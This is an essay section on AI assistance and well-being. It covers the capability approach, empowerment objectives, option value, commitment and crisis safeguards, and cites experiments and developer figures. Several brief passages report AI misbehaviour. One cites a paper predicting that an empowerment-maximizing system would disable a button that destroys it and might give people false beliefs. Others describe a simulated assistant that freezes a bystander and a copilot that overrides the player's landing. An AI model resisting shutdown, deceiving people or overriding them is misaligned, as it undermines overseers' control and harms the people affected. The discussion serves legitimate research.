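### Capabilities and conversion

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this idea into the capability approach. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the standard example of one person who fasts and another who starves. Both go without food, but only the one fasting has a real opportunity to eat.

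Conversion factors are the conditions that allow someone to turn a resource into a capability. They can be personal (such as health and literacy), social (such as laws and gender roles) or environmental (such as climate and distance). A bicycle lets a person do much more in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert. Suppose a town gives every resident the same resource, a voucher for an evening class. Marta still lacks the capability to attend because the last bus leaves at six, and her neighbor lacks it because her husband won't let her go out alone.

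A capability theorist would judge Marta's life by asking whether she could have more friends or more demanding work if she chose. If she could, and prefers her quiet evenings, she lacks nothing important. But if she stays in because she is afraid of the walk home, she lacks a capability even though she is content. Whether she has these options is often easier to find out than what she would want if she were fully informed.

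Sen declined to make a fixed list of capabilities and left the choice to public discussion. Nussbaum lists ten central ones: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes planning one's own life; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks a life that lacks even one of them falls short of human dignity, so a government should bring every citizen up to a threshold of each.

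Thresholds remove some of the need for weights. Extra play cannot make up for bodily health below the minimum, so nobody has to decide how much play a year of health is worth. But thresholds don't help a town choose between a clinic and a school when it can afford only one and its residents are below the minimum in both health and education. Ratti and Graves also point out that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's threshold lies.

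### Psychological well-being as a primary good

*Well-Being as a Primary Good* (Wren-Lewis, 2013) proposes adding psychological well-being, such as good feelings and satisfaction with life, to Rawls's list of primary goods. A severely depressed woman will find it hard to raise children, run a business or serve God, so the state can treat her depression without deciding which of these she ought to do.

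The proposal gives a reason to improve people's psychological well-being only as far as this helps them pursue their own aims. If someone is already content and doing what she wants, it would give an adviser no reason to try to make her happier. The link between feeling good and pursuing one's aims also seems weaker for people who already feel good than for people who feel bad, since a novelist who is delighted with her first draft, for example, may never write a second.

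In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch objects that Wren-Lewis's argument covers only the psychological part of well-being, and only as a means. He concludes that it cannot be a general account of well-being, though he allows that Wren-Lewis may not have intended it as one. The objection is less damaging if an adviser treats psychological well-being as one useful resource among several.

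Wren-Lewis's 2014 argument instead concerned a broader measure that also covers functioning, such as a sense of purpose. He held that this kind of well-being usually indicates how well a life is going overall, that people tend to care about it, and that it tends to improve their thinking and motivation. Hersch's complaint about conflicting measures applies here too, because his argument leaves open when to trust this measure over people's preferences.

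### How neutral the strategy is

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Money and a wide choice of careers help someone who wants to build a business, but do much less for someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a close religious community. She may be worse off if her neighbors use their new opportunities to leave. Rawls answered that no state can avoid affecting which ways of life flourish, but it can avoid aiming to favor any of them. This is a reasonable standard for a state whose main duty is to treat citizens fairly, but a weaker defense for an adviser, whose purpose is to benefit the person and who should therefore care about effects.

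People who find all of the goods useful may still want them in different proportions. Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, argues that when a theory aims at several means at once, it is generally possible to make everyone better off by departing from it. Suppose a charity gives each of two mothers four hours of childcare and four hours of tutoring a week. If one would rather have more childcare and the other more tutoring, both would gain by swapping some hours, but they would no longer have the equal shares the charity wanted. Kaplow thinks this should also trouble people who care about freedom or consent, presumably because both mothers would agree to the swap.

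The charity could let them swap. Capabilities are harder to swap, since nobody can hand over part of her health. But Kaplow is criticizing means-based theories put forward as ideals. An adviser who doesn't know what would make a person better off can't easily tell when departing from a means-based standard would benefit her, so means may still be the best thing to aim at.

Choosing a list of capabilities also requires a view about what matters. Ratti and Graves point out that the opportunity to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing, so not every opportunity can count. Nussbaum uses the idea of human dignity to decide which ones do, and her list looks like an objective list of goods restated as opportunities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being, which would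 mean that its users have to supply the values themselves.

Nussbaum replies that people with different religions and philosophies can accept the list for their own reasons, much as Sunstein's regulators can agree on a principle without agreeing on its justification. The list also consists of opportunities that people may turn down. Ira, who let his friendships lapse and was glad of it, still had the capability for friendship, so a capability theorist doesn't have to say he was missing something. This makes Nussbaum's list easier to accept than an ordinary objective list, though it still favors some values over others.

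Who writes the list of capabilities also matters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticizes Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. The same criticism could apply to a company that decides which abilities its AI assistant should help millions of users develop.

Hedonists have a more basic objection, which is that an opportunity nobody uses has no worth. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) contains a formula that a hedonist could accept. If f(w) is the situation that person i reaches by using capability f in situation w, the value of her capabilities is

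V(i, w) = max v(i, f(w))

which is the value of the best situation she can reach. Suppose that the best thing Marta can do on Sunday is take a walk worth 3 points, and the town adds a bus to a museum. If the museum is worth 5 points to her, the bus raises the value of her capabilities to 5. If it is worth only 2, the value stays at 3, and the bus makes no difference. (Empowerment, the machine-learning measure, doesn't depend on how good the results are for her.)

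A hedonist may still want Marta to have the bus, because her tastes could change. If there is a 20% chance that the museum will be worth 5 points to her next year, the bus adds an expected 0.4 points. She may also enjoy knowing that she could go. A hedonist can also say that fasting is better than starving largely because the person who fasts isn't frightened. But if Marta never takes the bus or thinks about it, a hedonist has to say that it did her no good. Sen disagrees, and in an essay in The New York Review of Books he describes individual freedom as a central value in judging a society. The disagreement matters when opportunities compete with enjoyment, as when an assistant could spend an hour either helping Marta study for a driving test she may never take or chatting with her about gardening.

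### Capability accounts of AI benefit

The most detailed application to AI is by London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They represent a person's functionings as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x is her resources, s is the conditions of her society, c is her own characteristics and f is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of all the combinations of functionings that she could reach by choosing different resources and uses. Her *real* freedom includes only the combinations that meet a threshold for every basic capability, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list.

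London and Heidari propose two conditions that any interaction with an AI system must meet to be permissible. The interaction must leave the person at least one way of living that meets all the thresholds. It must also protect the lives that she has most reason to choose by her own considered goals. If it removes one of those lives, she must still be able to reach another that is at least as good on each of her goals.

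Suppose enjoyment and achievement are Daniel's own goals. His third offer scored lower on both than the job with the violin maker, so an assistant could leave it out of a summary without harming him. Leaving out the violin maker's job, the best of the three for achievement, would violate the condition that protects his goals, even if the assistant believed he would be happier at the restaurant. London and Heidari never combine a person's goals into one score, so the assistant doesn't need to weight them. This also means their conditions can't determine which of the two better jobs Daniel should take.

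They also distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for her phone usually provides only a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit, which they call assistance, improves a person's basic capabilities or helps her advance her own plan of life. For example, an AI system could help an older woman in the early stages of cognitive decline to plan meals within her budget, avoid buying the same ingredients twice and follow recipes. It could also help a small-business owner who can't afford custom software to build a website.

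This account leans towards two of the main theories. Below the thresholds it works like an objective list, and above them it relies on people's well-informed, considered goals, much as an informed-desire theory does. A hedonist would object to helping someone carry out a considered plan that made them miserable.

London and Heidari allow an adviser to override a person's choice only when four conditions hold. The adviser must know what she would choose if well informed, she must be missing some fact, there must be no way to tell her in time, and the interference must not be worse for her than the mistake. Their example is a man who pulls a distracted friend off the wrong train. A chatbot can nearly always tell the user what she is missing, so it will rarely meet these conditions in conversation. London and Heidari also accept software that the user sets up to restrict herself, such as a program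 that stops her from sending emails when she is drunk.

London and Heidari's model describes a person's capabilities only at the time of the interaction and treats the person's values as fixed. An assistant that writes a student's essays may expand what he can do tonight but leave him unable to write his own a year later. Months of conversation with it could also change what he wants. London and Heidari leave both problems for later work, and they warn against using the model to automate ethical compliance.

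More recent work focuses on whether people can use what AI offers them. Ratti and Graves recommend that auditors of medical AI tools examine conversion factors. *CARE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI tools for sexual and reproductive health, counts a tool's design among these factors. It judges tools by what users are able to do and be, and does not accept usage statistics as a substitute. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that access to AI agents is a primary good in Rawls's sense. On this view, formal access is not enough, because people need an agent good enough to be useful to them.

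*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests whether language models take conversion factors into account. It contains 400 messages from fictional people in more than 80 regions, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organizations. These people don't state what limits them, but a reader can infer it. In one scenario, a PhD student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa may be useless to her.

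An automated judge scored the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower for giving advice the person could act on than for understanding the person's situation, by 24% on average. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for feasibility. No model averaged above 3.1 for the safety of its advice. When a child trapped in debt bondage at a brick kiln in Pakistan asked for help, models advised him to communicate clearly with his father and practice mindfulness.

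The judge used a different scoring guide for each quality, so a 4 for understanding may not mean the same as a 4 for feasibility, and the size of the drop is uncertain. Comparing models on the same quality is more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for feasibility but 0.09 points lower for safety, which suggests that improving one does not automatically improve the other. The judge agreed well with human annotators from the regions concerned, but all the messages were in English and residents had checked only half of the scenarios.

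### What an assistant would do for one user

Suppose Marta mentions that she used to sing. The assistant could tell her about a nearby choir, help her learn to read music again, find out whether she qualifies for a reduced fee, and take over some paperwork so that she has a free evening. This help would give her knowledge, skills, access and time. The assistant should also ask what has stopped her from joining a choir, because the answer determines which kind of help would be useful. For example, a list of choirs won't help if the last bus home leaves before rehearsals end.

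These forms of help can conflict. If the assistant fills in Marta's forms, she gains time but doesn't learn to do them herself, and she will struggle if the service closes. London and Heidari warn that relying on an AI system for important tasks makes people vulnerable to its failures. Marta may reasonably accept that risk for paperwork, but a trainee accountant probably shouldn't. To decide which kind of help to give, the assistant needs to know something about the user's plans.

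The strategy works best when a user knows what she wants but lacks the means to get it. It helps much less with Daniel, who already has the means to take either job, or with a user who would most enjoy an option she would never choose. Giving Marta a bus timetable also doesn't answer her question if she asks whether she *should* get out more.

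## Empowerment and keeping options open

Marta can't tell an assistant which life she would prefer if she had tried them all, and the assistant can't work it out for her. The assistant could still try to leave her able to choose many different lives. Some machine-learning researchers have turned this idea into a quantity, which they call empowerment, that a system can maximize. A separate argument for keeping options open is that a person who waits may learn something that improves her choice. Neither idea seems to require the assistant to know what is good for Marta.

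### Control measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005. A person's empowerment in a situation s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is her action or series of actions, S′ is the state of the world some time later, and I is the mutual information between them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

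I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For example, n equally likely states have an entropy of log₂ n. The maximum is over every way she might choose her actions, so the formula measures how much influence she could have, whatever she actually does.

Suppose each of Marta's actions leads to one of four places. Her action fully determines where she ends up, so the second term is 0. The first term is largest when she is equally likely to go to each place, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant unlocks a door to four more places, she can reach eight, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. She gains this bit even if the new places are empty storerooms that nobody would want to visit.

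She also needs control over which outcome she gets. Suppose she can press one of two switches, one for a lamp on the left and one for a lamp on the right. If the switches always work, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If each lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. If each lights a lamp at random, she has none, although either lamp may still come on.

Measured empowerment also depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. If states that differ only in Marta's choice of mug count as distinct, an assistant that offers her 40 mugs gives her 5.3 bits of empowerment, while one that offers her eight careers gives her 3. Someone has to decide that careers matter more than mugs, and empowerment was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

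### Helping without guessing the goal

Researchers first used empowerment mainly to motivate artificial agents that had no outside reward. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed using it to help a person whose aim the assistant doesn't know. In their example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to use, and two of the others lead to the same place, so the robot can maximize her empowerment by opening only two.

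They then simulated a person on a grid with heavy blocks in her way. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square she wanted to reach. When she started in the center with blocks on all four sides, an assistant that maximized her empowerment enabled her to reach her goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. Another assistant tried to infer her goal from her movements. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, it also succeeded in every trial and needed only 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded in 55% of trials when neither candidate was correct, and in 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. Sometimes it pushed a block onto the square she wanted, and she then waited beside the block, which gave it no more information about her goal.

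Giving someone options was slower than helping them reach a known goal, but much safer than helping them reach the wrong one. When it's clear that Daniel wants to make violins, an assistant should probably just help him become a violin maker.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so they simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the end points varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a small bonus for this variety. The second copilot mostly kept the craft slow and steady. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player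 and hovered, since a craft can reach far more places from the air than from the ground.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the maximum in the formula with what the person actually does. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between her actions and later states, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. The algorithm learns to predict later states with and without knowing her latest action, and the assistant's reward is the gap between the two predictions. For example, if her action doubles the probability of the state that follows, the reward is 1 bit.

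They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new method, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the partner's goals, and 5 for the method from *AvE*. The new method also came first in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. In one episode the assistant followed its partner's lead. It waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although finishing a different pot that was nearly full might have been quicker.

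Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that she could eventually reach any state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so she is as likely to want to sit in a storeroom as to see a friend. If real goals cluster around a few things, as the research on goals and well-being suggests, we can conclude much less about real people from the proof.

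Effective empowerment is also a flawed measure of how good a person's situation is, because an action that is certain in advance carries no information about the future. A woman who has happily walked the same route every morning for ten years would score close to zero while walking it, however many other routes she could take. An assistant that maximized the score would have a reason to steer her into situations where she hasn't made up her mind.

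### Completing what is predictable

The same property is useful in a coding assistant. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) argues that when a programmer types a predictable line, her typing has little influence on what the program will become. An assistant should write that line for her and stop when she has a real decision to make.

The Empower method trains an assistant on finished programs, without ratings from users. It cuts each program off at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each piece of text that came next. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 90%, the running product is 95%, 90%, 86% and then 77%, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces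 and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In simulations, one language model acted as the programmer and another as the assistant. On average, Empower nearly tripled the share of hard problems solved, compared with a more conventional way of training on the same programs. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, who each spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model that could write only short passages. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

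| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other model. A smaller majority (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance in a group this size. Participants accepted roughly 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other model, so they seem to have liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less with unwanted suggestions. The study is good evidence that programmers prefer a restrained assistant, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal, since other ways of making an assistant brief and cautious might have pleased them as much.

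The method may not transfer well to the rest of life, because predictable words are sometimes the important ones. "I do" is very predictable at a wedding, but few couples would want an assistant to say it for them. A student might also need to write the routine parts of a program herself in order to learn.

### When one person's options cost another's

An assistant that reserves every good meeting room for a manager gives her more options and her colleagues fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They generated 400 layouts and measured how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

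| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any decrease, so an assistant whose effect on bystanders was as likely to be good as bad would score about 50%. Most of these figures therefore don't show systematic harm, but the 96% clearly does. The assistant with that score froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user, probably because her movements interfered with the goal it had inferred. The assistant that maximized empowerment had already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less to gain from freezing her. But it did harm in other ways. In one layout, it moved onto the square the bystander wanted and stayed there.

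In a smaller test, an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment left the bystander better off in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had harmed her, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her own goals less often as a result. The sum weights both people equally, but nothing in the definition of empowerment supports equal weights over any others.

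Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a rule for weighing people's power against each other. They first measure one person's power by her chance of reaching each of many possible goals:

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + …)

where C₁ is her chance of attaining the first goal, with a discount for delay. If she can be sure of reaching any of k goals, she has log₂ k bits. Squaring the chances rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, is worth 0.

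They then combine people's power so that losses to the weakest count most. With their milder settings, the total is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−power) over everyone. Suppose Marta and her neighbor have two options each, which is 1 bit of power, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the total is 0. If an assistant leaves Marta with only one option and gives her neighbor 1,000, the sum becomes 1 + 1/1,000 and the total falls slightly below 0. No number of extra options for the neighbor could make up for Marta's loss. This protection is weaker when more people gain. With two neighbors, the sum starts at 1.5, and leaving Marta with one option raises the total if each neighbor ends up with more than four. A stricter setting would protect her against gains to three neighbors.

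Under the power formula, a system should also limit how many options it offers, because people make mistakes. Suppose someone is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. If we ignore delay, she has 0.63 bits of power with two options, because she picks the right one 88% of the time. With six options she picks it 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits, and with 20 she picks it 28% of the time and has only 0.65 bits. Six is about the best number for her. If she never made mistakes, Klyubin's measure would always favor more options.

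The same reasoning supports asking for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, one confirmation raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from about 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly.

Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behavior. They expect such a system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, since destroying it would permanently end its help. They think it might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make everyone less able to reach their goals. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as good in itself would call that a harm, even if the deceived people ended up with more options.

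The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The only test so far is in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). In a small grid, a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal, and the robot didn't know what her goal was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The result shows that the method can work, but opening a door is almost the easiest case for any theory of well-being. The test doesn't show how the method would handle a choice that rules out other choices.

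### Waiting to learn which theory is true

The argument for preserving options doesn't need a measure of empowerment. Suppose two theories of well-being are equally likely, and a person must make one of two irreversible choices. Each choice is worth 10 to her if its theory is true and 0 if it isn't. Choosing now has an expected value of 5. Waiting costs 1 and reveals the true theory with probability q. If it does, she chooses correctly and gets 10, and if it doesn't, she is back to 5. The expected value of waiting is

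10q + 5(1 − q) − 1 = 4 + 5q

which is greater than 5 only if q is above 0.2. The evidence need not be conclusive. A hint that points to the right theory 60% of the time would also break even, since 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

More generally, if p is her credence in the likelier theory, G is the gain from a correct choice and c is the cost of waiting, then waiting is better when

q > c / ((1 − p) × G)

If the gain and the loss from waiting stay the same but her credence is 80%, she should wait only if q is above 0.5. If her credence is above 90%, she should never wait, because even if she were certain to learn the answer, she would lose more by waiting than she could expect to gain.

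A person who always waits for certainty can lose as much by waiting as the choice is worth. If she loses 1 unit of value in each round she waits, and each round has a 0.1 probability of revealing the truth, she will wait ten rounds on average and lose 10 units, the full value of a choice worth 10. Some options also disappear while she waits. For example, a couple who wait until they are 50 to decide whether to have children can usually no longer conceive.

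The weak point in the argument is q, because a year's delay is very unlikely to tell Daniel whether hedonism is true. Waiting can still be valuable because he might learn other things, such as whether he enjoys carving wood for eight hours a day or misses company while he does it. These facts matter on every theory, though hedonists and objective-list theorists would draw different conclusions from them. So the argument justifies keeping options open mostly because people don't know what their lives will be like, and much less because they don't know which theory is right.

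Daniel may not learn these facts just by waiting, either. He will learn much more about violin making from a week at the workshop than from thinking about it at home. An assistant could help him ask the violin maker for a trial and the restaurant for more time to decide. This would raise q and lower c, and suggesting it is usually better than telling him to keep his options open.

### What options are worth on each theory

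A hedonist values an option only for its effects, so the storerooms would add nothing to Marta's life. More choices can also make people feel worse. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either 24 or 6 jams for tasting in a grocery store. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only about 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with about 30% at the smaller one. However, a 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments found that the average effect of having more options was close to zero, with large differences between studies. Too much choice seems to burden some people in some situations, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a longer list will help or that it will hurt.

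Being able to change one's mind can also be unpleasant. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert asked photography students to keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could swap their print later liked it less than those whose choice was final, although students had not expected this to make a difference. A hedonist might conclude that an AI assistant should sometimes help people make a choice final. But little depends on which photograph someone keeps, and a person who has irrevocably chosen the wrong country to live in may not come to like it so easily.

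A desire theorist has more reason to like empowerment, because a person with more control over her future can fulfill more of the desires she might have. But only the desires she has, or would have if informed, count towards her well-being. If Marta wants a quiet life, having four new places to go doesn't make her better off on this theory. She might even want fewer options. A man trying to give up alcohol may want none in the house, and an assistant that respects his desire about how his life goes overall would leave it off the shopping list.

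Empowerment is an incomplete measure of the autonomy that some objective-list theorists value, because autonomy usually means something more, such as choosing for one's own reasons. A person who has a hundred options but always picks whatever the last advertisement suggested can reach many states but has little autonomy. Most lists also include friendship and achievement, and people can't get far with either while keeping every alternative open.

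### The case for commitment

Myers and colleagues give an example of what is wrong with maximizing empowerment. A family with a new child can vacation in far fewer places, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. The lander had the same fault when it hovered because landing would end the player's options, even though she was trying to land.

Some commitments reduce a person's options now and give her different ones later. A medical student has few free evenings for years, and then a choice of work she could not otherwise have had. Measured over ten years, her options might favor medical school, while measured over one year they would show a loss. The grid experiments of Yang and colleagues used a horizon of three steps. A longer horizon helps with medical school, but not with vows, which are meant to keep some options closed.

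A marriage or a promise is valuable partly because it rules out some options. If Marta's old friend has promised to drive her to the hospital whenever she needs it, Marta can stop worrying and doesn't need to keep a list of alternatives. A friend who decided each time might drive her just as often and still be less valuable to her. Heitzig and Potham accept a version of this point, since their system makes binding commitments about its own behavior so that people can plan around it. People can also make binding commitments to each other, and those who do give up some of their own power.

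Each of the main theories can explain why commitment is often good for the person who makes it. A hedonist can point to the relief of no longer having to decide. A desire theorist can say that some people want to be the kind of person who stays, and that always reconsidering whether to leave would frustrate that desire. An objective-list theorist can say that deep friendship and mastery of a craft take decades of turning other things down. None of these reasons applies to every commitment. A monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood lost the chance at other lives before he knew what they were, and all three theorists might wish someone had kept a few open for him.

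The monk and the married couple differ mainly in what each knew when their options closed and whether they closed those options themselves. An assistant can often find out both by asking. It can reasonably encourage a nineteen-year-old who wants to sign a ten-year contract tonight to take more time, but it should help a woman who has thought for years about becoming a nun, and is glad to have decided, to carry out her decision.

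## Preventing clear harms first

An assistant may not know whether joining a convent would be good for a particular woman, but still be sure that severe depression would be bad for her whether or not she joins. Some philosophers think an adviser should start from judgments like this one, first helping people avoid what clearly ruins lives and leaving them to work out for themselves what makes a life excellent.

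### What the theories agree is bad

Severe depression is bad on every main theory of well-being. A hedonist points to how bad it feels. A desire theorist points out that depressed people struggle to get what they want and often stop wanting things they used to care about. An objective-list theorist notes that it cuts people off from their friends and work.

Theories of well-being largely agree that severe pain, isolation, addiction and early death are bad for people. Being dead isn't unpleasant, but a hedonist can say that someone who dies young misses decades of pleasure. A desire theorist can say that she misses things she wanted, and an objective-list theorist can say that she misses goods on the list. Isolation is bad on every theory only for people who don't want it, so the happy hermit is an exception. Actual-desire theories have trouble explaining why addiction is bad for Parfit's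 imagined addict, whose cravings are always satisfied. But real addicts run out of money and drugs and lose their jobs, so addiction usually frustrates most of what they want. Harms this severe are like the opposite of Rawls's primary goods, because they get in the way of almost any plan.

The claim that harms should come first might mean that they are easier to identify than goods, easier to measure, or more important. A developer could reject the last of these and still start with harms because it can make progress on them.

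### Whether harms matter more

Writers usually trace the claim that harms matter more than benefits to Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that a suffering person makes a direct moral appeal for help, and that there is no comparable call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He wanted public policy to minimize avoidable suffering instead of maximizing happiness.

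Popper was writing about what people owe one another. A developer could follow him by spending its next million dollars on users in crisis rather than contented ones, without implying that a user should give up joy in her own life to avoid pain. People seem to make a similar distinction. In the 2012 survey by Benjamin, Heffetz and their co-authors, avoiding pain ranked much higher when respondents chose a policy for everyone than when they chose for themselves.

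The strictest version of the view, on which only suffering counts, has an unacceptable result, which R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958. A ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so, because this would prevent all future suffering. The strict version also implies that early death is not a harm, and that a painless death would benefit nearly everyone, because nearly everyone will suffer again, even if only from a toothache.

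A milder version gives absolute priority only to suffering above some threshold, such as torture. Its defenders have to explain why a minute just above the threshold matters more than ten years just below it. Other views give suffering extra weight rather than absolute priority. Suppose a marathon causes a runner 12 points of pain and brings her 20 points of satisfaction. If pain counts once, she gains 8 points by running, and if it counts double, she loses 4. But there is no natural unit for comparing pain with pleasure, so it isn't clear what "double" adds. If she knows exactly how the race feels and would gladly run it again, a critic can say that doubling overstates the pain.

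### Harms that come with something else

Harms are harder to identify when they are tied to something the person values. A hedonist would have good reason to give a widow a pill that removed her grief without side effects. Many widows would refuse it because they don't want to feel nothing about a husband's death, and a desire theorist would support them. An objective-list theorist might add that grieving is part of having loved someone. All three would probably want to help a widow who still couldn't get out of bed two years later. Psychiatrists also distinguish ordinary grief from a disorder. Since 2022 the main American diagnostic manual has included prolonged grief disorder, which adults can be diagnosed with only if the death happened at least a year ago.

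Observers can be wrong about how much harm a disability causes. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of people with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Anyone who judges lives by pleasure or satisfaction should conclude that many disabled people are doing well. An objective-list theorist who counts health as a good has to say that they lack one good. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes disagrees, arguing that a physical disability makes a person different but not, by itself, worse off, although prejudice and inaccessible buildings can harm disabled people.

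Early death is bad on every theory, but a risk of early death may be worth taking. Suppose a climber has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on a mountain each year, and would lose 40 good years if she died. Each year of climbing shortens her life by about two weeks on average. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist would both count those two weeks as a loss, but both could think the climbing is worth it.

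Fasting is harder for an assistant to judge, because it can harm one person and not another. A Muslim woman who goes without food from dawn to sunset during Ramadan is hungry, but she may want to fast and enjoy the meals she shares afterwards. A teenager with an eating disorder may skip as many meals and give the same religious reason, so an assistant can't tell the two apart by the number of meals they skip.

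The theories disagree most about vocations that can be painful for decades. A hospice nurse might come home sad most evenings and never want another job. A hedonist might advise her to leave unless the work also brings her enough joy, while a desire theorist and most objective-list theorists would tell her to stay.

In all these cases the theorists can agree that the pain or the risk is bad taken on its own, but they disagree about what makes it worth enduring. Their agreement is most useful when a severe harm brings the person nothing she values, as with the toothache or most depression.

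### What assistants do

Developers have applied the strategy mainly to suicide and self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence. They train the model to respond with sympathy, to avoid confirming a delusion and to suggest human help. They also run classifiers, small models that scan conversations for signs of risk. When a classifier flags a conversation on Claude.ai, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Anthropic gets the listings from ThroughLine, whose helpline network covers more than 170 countries.

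ChatGPT users can name an adult as a Trusted Contact. When an automated system flags a serious concern about a user, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team then reviews the case, and if they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice. The feature is optional, and NPR (2026) found it hard to discover. A producer who signed up for ChatGPT was not told about it, and when she asked the voice assistant, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

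### How often, and how well

AI developers publish figures on how often users show signs of crisis, but no comparable figures on users' friendships or achievements, which supports the claim that harms are easier to measure. The main crisis figures are a year old. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

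ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, and Platformer calculated that these shares amounted to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than one billion. If the shares have stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

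The developers also test how well their models respond. The table gives the share of responses or conversations that met each company's own standard.

| Test | Measured by | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | OpenAI, October 2025 | 77% | 91% |
| Difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems | OpenAI, October 2025 | 27% | 92% |
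| Difficult conversations about emotional reliance | OpenAI, October 2025 | 50% | 97% |
| Single messages showing clear risk of self-harm | Anthropic, December 2025 | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations about suicide and self-harm | Anthropic, December 2025 | 56% | 86% |
| Long simulated conversations about self-harm | OpenAI, reported October 2026 | 86% | about 99% |

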